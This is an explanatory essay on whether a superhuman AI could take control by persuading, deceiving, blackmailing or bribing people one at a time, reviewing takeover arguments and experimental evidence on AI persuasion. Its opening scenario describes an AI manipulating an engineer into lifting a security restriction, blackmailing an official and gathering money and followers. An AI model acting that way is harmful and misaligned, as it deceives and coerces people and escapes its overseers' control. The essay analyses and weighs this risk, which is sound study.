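# Could a superhuman AI take control by persuading or coercing people one at a time?

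## What is the claim that an AI could take control one person at a time?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence discuss several ways an AI might gain power over people against their interests. In one of them, the AI convinces, deceives, threatens or pays people one at a time until enough of them, or the few who matter, do what it wants. Most of the other ways involve computer break-ins, robots or new weapons, which the AI doesn't need at first in this scenario.

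Suppose an AI runs on a company's servers and can exchange messages with the outside world. It has no body, army or political office. It tells an engineer that a security restriction is ruining an important test, and she lifts the restriction. A retired investor who has talked with it every evening for a year moves his savings into an account it controls. An official who would normally open an inquiry holds off because the AI knows about his affair. Thousands of users who trust it more than they trust their friends post, protest and vote as it advises. None of these people knows about the others, but together they give the AI access, money, protection and a following.

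In published versions of the story, the AI targets more powerful people. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI that backs a portfolio of human proxies (people who act in the world on its behalf, knowingly or not) and puts more effort behind those who make progress. The essay names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. Software developers everywhere use these companies' models to write code, so an AI with a company's head on its side could ship spyware almost anywhere. It could also reach nearly a billion people through the company's chat service. Another online post, *levels of superpersuasion*, explains that this route gets so much attention because persuasion is one of the few ways a system without a body could start to cause physical harm.

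### Where the idea came from

The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists the other five as amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

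Such a takeover could end in a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An AI takeover is only one way a singleton could form. A democratic world republic could also be one, and whether a single mind could ever fill the role is disputed.

Later writers asked whether persuasion might become dangerous before any superintelligence exists. Daniel Kokotajlo speculated that persuasion tools would improve along with language models. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes proposed a test for "highly competent persuasion". A person first learns that the AI may lie, manipulate and show fake videos, then talks with it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, people come away trusting it more than their other sources of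 information, at least for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such a system would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance for a companion with roughly the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner. She called these numbers "very made-up", and judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of the more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals of their own.

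Some AI industry leaders also take the idea seriously. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" it surpassed people in general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion here means being clearly better at influencing people than the best human persuaders are. In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would fall to "super persuasive super intelligences".

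### The five premises

Taken apart, the scenario rests on five premises:

1. The AI reaches the people it needs, and they pay attention.
2. It moves them much further than a skilled human could.
3. The effect lasts, and it turns into action.
4. The separate successes add up to power.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The scenario as described needs all five premises to hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. For illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. But the premises also trade off against one another. An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people can succeed with a smaller effect on each, and a bribe or threat only has to work until the person has done what the AI wants, even if it doesn't change their mind permanently.

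Critics have disputed each of the five premises. Tadepalli largely grants the second, at least for conversations in experiments, but disputes the first. Participants in a study have agreed to listen, unlike people who answer the door to a political canvasser or strangers who receive messages from an AI.

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects the second premise in its strongest form. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes him as saying that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." Barnes gives a more general reason for doubt. Our ancestors benefited both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks for a stranger to exploit. Her argument covers short encounters with someone the target has no reason to trust, and is much less reassuring about a companion or adviser the target has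 known for several years.

On the third premise, Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change, but changing it achieves less. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) draw on older psychology to caution similarly that a person can appear persuaded without lastingly changing their behaviour.

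The objections to the last two premises are more about society than about minds. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* attributes them to a friend of its author, who thinks the market for power is mostly efficient, so ambitious people are already competing for every easy way to get it. He also argues that people adapt, so a society that notices strange things happening will start to push back, whereas a computer can be taken over in a moment. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did take over states. Those cases show that one person working through others can do it, but they are weaker evidence that anyone, however clever, could do it on purpose and on schedule. The essay answers that the AI could back a portfolio of many proxies and expect most to fail.

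The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a broader doubt about the fourth premise in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Davis questions the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares an advanced AI and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison.

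### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and exchange

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what a person believes, wants or does through communication. Suppose an AI asks a technician at a data centre to leave an outside network connection open overnight, and he does so because of what it wrote. The AI has persuaded him in this sense, whatever else the message contained. The narrower terms describe how the message worked.

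| Form of influence | How it works | What the AI tells the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | A backup will fail if the connection closes at midnight, and here is the log so that he can check |
| Manipulation | Deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness, so as to bypass or distort their judgment | His manager has already approved it (she has not), and everyone will blame him if the backup fails |
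| Coercion | A threat to make the person worse off if they refuse | His wife will receive his private messages unless he leaves it open |
| Exchange | An offer to make the person better off if they agree | He will receive $2,000 if he leaves it open |

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that some authors use "persuasion" for every form of influence, including threats, while others reserve it for reasoned argument. The paper itself counts rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion, but not coercion. It defines deception as the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

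Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgment. One influential theory holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but people usually notice when they are being nagged. Real conversations also mix the forms. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise but also shames the client about their body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice.

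Measuring how much an AI changes people's beliefs and behaviour does not show whether sound arguments or manipulation caused the change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes in 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India after they talked with an AI. It called the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because both sound arguments and manipulative ones could have contributed. How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

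Whether the AI persuades honestly or deceptively may matter less for control than for ethics. If the technician checks the log, finds it accurate and leaves the connection open, the connection is just as open as if the AI had lied. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can lead to harm when the person lacks an important fact, and an AI that chooses which true things to mention has considerable influence over which facts the person lacks.

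The line between coercion and exchange depends on the baseline used to judge whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off. Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. In an example Kiener takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, an owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

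An AI could easily put people in a milder version of that position. For example, an assistant might do a man's paperwork for a year and then refuse to continue unless he does it a favour. This is a threat when compared with the help he has been getting, but an offer when compared with what the assistant owed him, which may be nothing.

An AI could also combine forms of influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, observes that a threat may work better when it comes with a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in. Deception and coercion together can create the illusion that there is no way out.

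### What counts as "superpersuasion"

Much of the disagreement over whether an AI could do such things is about what "superpersuasion" means. Caplan denies that talk can compel. Someone can agree with him completely and still think that an AI could use blackmail, bribery or a plausible lie to get the technician to leave the connection open. Some people who expect superpersuasion count all of those methods as part of it, along with hypnosis and drugs. A sceptic who takes the word to mean ordinary conversation with an irresistible effect is therefore rejecting a claim that these people never made.

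A small experiment with human persuaders shows how easily different meanings of persuasion get mixed up. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, the newsletter writer for Manifold, a play-money prediction market, describes posting a question that he would settle as "no" unless other users persuaded him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to hold out. Over the following month people argued, pleaded, threatened him with bad ratings and offered him cat pictures. On the last day several pledged large donations to charity, and he settled on "yes". Donations came to about $4,000, roughly half of which he thought people might have given anyway. He credits both the users' persuasion and the money, but he resists defining persuasion so that an AI's persuasive power depends only on how much it can spend on bribes. He would rather keep the term for getting people to do something they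 have deliberately decided not to do.

*Levels of superpersuasion* sorts the possible meanings of "superpersuasion" by strength. The lowest level is sub-human, and the next is ordinary human persuasion, such as that of a friend who really wants something or a good car salesman. The third is that of a charismatic leader, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause. The fourth, "hypnotic", has two versions. In the weaker one, the AI is no more persuasive than history's most charismatic leaders, but it works on a great many people at once and fits the message to each. In the stronger one, it can get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands. The highest level is arbitrary control, where the right sounds or words produce any action the body can perform. The post says that anything beyond the weaker hypnotic version would be surprising.

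Other writers use similar words for very different levels of persuasive ability. Clark (2026) put "superpersuasion" in the headline of a newsletter, *Import AI 462*, about experiments in which AI systems changed people's minds more than expert humans did. That result is real, but it falls far short of anything Caplan had in mind. Bostrom also set a much higher standard, under which an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Evidence that AI beats professional canvassers therefore does little to establish Bostrom's version. Caplan's ten words do little to refute the scenario either, because an AI could succeed with influence well short of compulsion if it reached enough people or the right ones.

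### Talking to people and running things

An AI could also gain power by running firms, armies or ministries. Employees follow a manager's instructions because of their contracts and salaries, and soldiers obey whoever holds the higher rank, so an AI in charge would not have to win over each of them. *Levels of superpersuasion* calls this a particularly strong angle, because an AI could get people to do a great deal without any special gift for persuasion if it ran a company or a government much better than any human.

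The two routes call for different evidence. A finding that chatbots shift few votes would be weak evidence about an AI that manages a supply chain or a payroll. Tadepalli similarly sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, because the studies he examines measure the direct communication of information and opinions. The two routes can also combine. An AI that wins over the head of a company can then use the company to send instructions to employees who have never communicated with it.

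## Are today's AI systems better persuaders than people?

Today's AI systems are better persuaders than people in short text conversations with strangers. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, researchers tested AI systems against paid amateurs, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI systems changed people's minds more than any of these groups did. But the scenario's second premise requires an AI that can change people's minds much more than a skilled human could.

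### What a ten-point shift means

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants read a statement, such as "Britain should raise the tax on air travel", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They talk with an AI that argues for one side, then rate the statement again. A control group gets no persuasive message. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points (pp).

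A ten-point shift moves someone mildly opposed to the tax from 40 to an undecided 50, while someone who starts at 20 ends at 30 and still opposes it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

Ten points is also an average. Everyone might move by ten points, or one person in ten might move from one end of the scale to the other while the rest don't change their minds. Real results fall somewhere in between. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average, but 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more.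 An AI that needed to persuade only a few people could look for people like them.

### AI against expert humans

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, then exchanged live typed messages with an AI or a human, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

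The researchers gave most of the human persuaders strong financial incentives. Everyone except the randomly recruited laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
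| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As above, about £10 bonus per conversation, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
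| 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI therefore had nearly three times the effect of a random layperson and roughly one and a half times that of an elite debater. That counts as superhuman persuasion in this setting, but the AI's lead over the debaters was only about five points on a hundred-point scale.

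After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The coaching tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point.

A few exceptional people might match an AI even if the average person in their group does not, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each layperson's and debater's effect separately. The most persuasive, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI systems' average in those experiments. The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. It was 8.7 pp for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for someone three-quarters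 of the way up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more. This is better evidence for the scenario's third premise, that influence turns into action, than any change in a rating. But a pound one has just received is easy to give away, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results might differ for large donations or votes.

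The format also suited the AI, because experts who make their living by talking had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or start writing while they waited for a reply, and the researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed them down. Humans might do better in spoken or face-to-face conversation. Other kinds of expert, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might also do better, but the experiments didn't include any.

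The people being persuaded were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. They had never met their human persuaders, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. This matters for the scenario because an official deciding whether to open an inquiry can ask colleagues she has trusted for years. The experiments also didn't test an AI that the person had trusted for years. Each conversation stood alone, and although many participants came back for further sessions, those were on different issues.

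### Why the AI systems won

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test how much these differences in speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of less than two points.

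Slower, shorter replies contained less information. The number of factual claims that someone could look up fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. The AI seems to have lost its advantage more because it gave less information than because it became less pleasant to talk to.

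Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted statistically for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

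Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt the other side had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

The claim count probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made only four or five afterwards. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but only tied with them. The restriction also changed speed, length and information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways more claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might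 treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but the researchers told some participants they were talking with a chatbot and others that it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded, which leaves little point in trying to change it.

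An earlier study of debates with GPT-4 also found that people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. However, as FBK Magazine noted, changing their minds might have led people to guess that they were talking with an AI. Tomaino's design avoids this problem because the researchers chose what each person believed. Stanford University (2025) describes a related finding by Tormala and Lu that people are more open to messages that oppose their views when they think an AI wrote them, because they regard AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

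Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking with an AI, so this openness may explain little of the AI's lead in their experiments. It could give an extra advantage to an adviser that people know is an AI. It also suggests that telling people they are talking with an AI would be a weak defence.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

If the best AI systems already persuade better than people, it matters which changes would increase their lead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared 19 models on 707 political issues. By Simon's count, the study involved more than 42,000 people in Britain.

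| Change to the AI | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade most (open models only) | 2.3 pp |
| Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 pp |

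Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers trained them all for conversation in the same way, but size was a poor guide to persuasiveness among leading companies' models. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equal in size and differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 percentage points that the study estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

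The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which had no detectable effect. The other was to have the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and have a second model, trained on past conversations, choose one. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasion at that level therefore doesn't require a leading laboratory's computers, and a company's safeguards on its own model wouldn't stop someone who ran a small open one. The same method added only about 0.6 pp for the leading companies' models.

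The AI's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners have used, moral reframing (recasting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences), did worse than the simple instruction.

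A conversation was also between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers estimated that combining every favourable setting would produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points overall and 26.5 percentage points among people who initially disagreed.

Experiments during real election campaigns found similar effects, though their size varied widely between countries. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

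The American shift is small, but it's about four times the effect of the traditional political advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on surprise.

Facts also mattered in Canada. A chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. These results are stated intentions in an experiment, and evidence from actual campaigns has been much harder to find.

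### Does it help to know the person?

An AI that works on people one at a time could study each person and tailor its arguments to them, but this has added little to persuasion in short political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave models each person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the more elaborate versions, they also used nine other facts, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or choose its replies. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

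Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the much larger British study. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that tailoring made no significant difference to which candidate people chose, but it did make a chatbot better at making supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, more likely to vote.

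*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) is the main evidence on the other side. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* reports that the AI was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. That is a relative change in likelihood, so it can't be compared directly with a gain of 0.43 points. The British study deserves more weight on how much an AI gains from knowing a few facts about a stranger, because it was far larger and tried several methods.

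A companion or an assistant could learn far more than a few facts from a year of someone's messages, such as what they fear or whom they want to impress. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge. They also concerned opinions on public questions, where the best arguments may be much the same for everyone. But to persuade an engineer to lift a security restriction, an AI has to know what she is working on and why the restriction annoys her.

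Knowing whom to approach may be more useful. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to sort participants by how easily the AI could persuade them. The gap between the effects of arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

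### Does the AI have to tell the truth?

The most persuasive settings in the *Science* study also made the AI less accurate. A fact-checking model, which the researchers had tested against human fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

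Lying doesn't seem to have produced the gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to Waldron, David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the election studies, suggested that an AI pressed for more and more facts may run out of true ones.

In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, AI was about as good at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, as at persuading them not to. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version changed belief by similar amounts in both directions, so its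 safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them.

When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect in promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect in debunking them stayed at 11.0. The drop was partly because the AI stopped arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would find few errors.

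Newer models differed widely in how readily they would promote falsehoods. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in them by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 complied in only about a fifth of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses. But in a takeover scenario, this protects people only if the AI that talks to them also refuses, and keeps refusing.

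In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversation with a second one in which the AI rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Such a correction depends on someone finding out what the AI told the person, which is harder when the conversation is private.

The other reason is that people seem more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after their conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the conspiracy by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief by more than 20 points, raised that share by less than 9 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically clear. An AI that needed its converts to recruit others would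 have to overcome their caution about speaking publicly.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the policy experiments to rate the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

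Shorter follow-ups fit the same pattern. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure for the American election experiment at roughly a third.

An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a remaining shift of 1.9 points would not give an AI a loyal following. It matters less that the effect fades if the AI needs someone to act only once, such as by sharing a password or signing a document. To keep people on its side, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

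## Why has the effect been hard to find outside experiments?

Outside experiments, an AI has to get people to discuss a subject before it can change their minds about it, and few people will. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment by the Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla, provides the clearest evidence that this matters. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

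Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points aren't directly comparable with the ten-point shifts in most other experiments, because they measure how many people changed their answer rather than how far people moved along a scale. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, which would make an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

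The open conversation shows that these people were willing to reconsider the policy. The covert chatbot seems mainly to have had few chances to argue for it, since someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter has no reason to bring up economic policy. But the subject may have come up fairly often, and arguments slipped into other conversations may be weak. If chances were rare, an AI attempting a takeover could do much better by raising the subject itself, but if hidden arguments are weak, it would have to argue openly.

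An AI might lose little persuasive power by arguing openly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning made no detectable difference. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (July 2026), a British experiment, found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduces persuasion. Even if the British result is right, many people in Kalla's third group changed their minds during an openly persuasive conversation.

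However, the participants had that conversation because a study assigned it to them. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. On this account, people are safe from AI persuasion mostly because they don't start the conversation, and much less because they would resist it if they did.

### Reaching people and convincing them

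Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in them receives the message. For a whole population, the two steps multiply:

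shift in the population = share of people reached × shift among those reached

In one experiment, researchers asked 5,198 people about letting undocumented immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the idea. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups. A second experiment compared a newer model with ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

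Chatbots soon got better at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. So the researcher who found the small effect in the field experiment does not doubt that chatbots can persuade.

The first step has improved much less. The 2025 paper estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, persuading a million voters would cost $48 million to $74 million, which a well-funded national campaign could afford. But the paper also found traditional methods much easier to scale up. A campaign can't buy a million people who want to chat with its bot the way it can buy more television time.

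### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns tried chatbots on real voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used AI to text voters even though he was "personally pretty against AI". Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

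In the one campaign for which Tadepalli gives figures, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to chat with an AI about politics.

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 17,000 of them (1.7%) reply. If all of them shifted as much as people did in the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, about 3,600 would change their answer on the policy, or 0.36% of the voters contacted. If only those who stayed for an hour shifted, the number would be about 360 to 710. In a very close race, 3,600 people can decide the result, but changing someone's answer to a policy question is probably easier than changing their vote.

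Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of this spending, lost heavily, and Tadepalli reports that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective. However, this is weak evidence of how persuasive AI can be. AI may make advertisements cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't argue with them, and in experiments a conversation with an AI persuades people considerably more than a single message does.

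Tadepalli puts more weight on the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds, the party that sent most of them should have gained support late in the campaign and done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because a polling error combines everything the pollsters missed, including who refused to answer, who turned out and what happened in the last week. The advertisements might have gained Republicans half a point while other things lost them four and a half. Polls would also already have counted anyone who changed their mind in September, so the error could only reflect late persuasion. And the party breakdown covers spending on advertisements, not on chatbots. A ten-point effect would have been hard to miss, but half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Campaigns could measure the effect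 of AI texts by choosing at random which voters receive them and comparing those voters with the rest.

### Propaganda without readers

Foreign propagandists have had fewer scruples than political campaigns but, as far as anyone can tell, have been no more successful. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many of them used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

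That first report covers much weaker models than today's. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and successful ones may be harder to catch. But these operations failed because they had hardly any readers, which a more persuasive model wouldn't have fixed.

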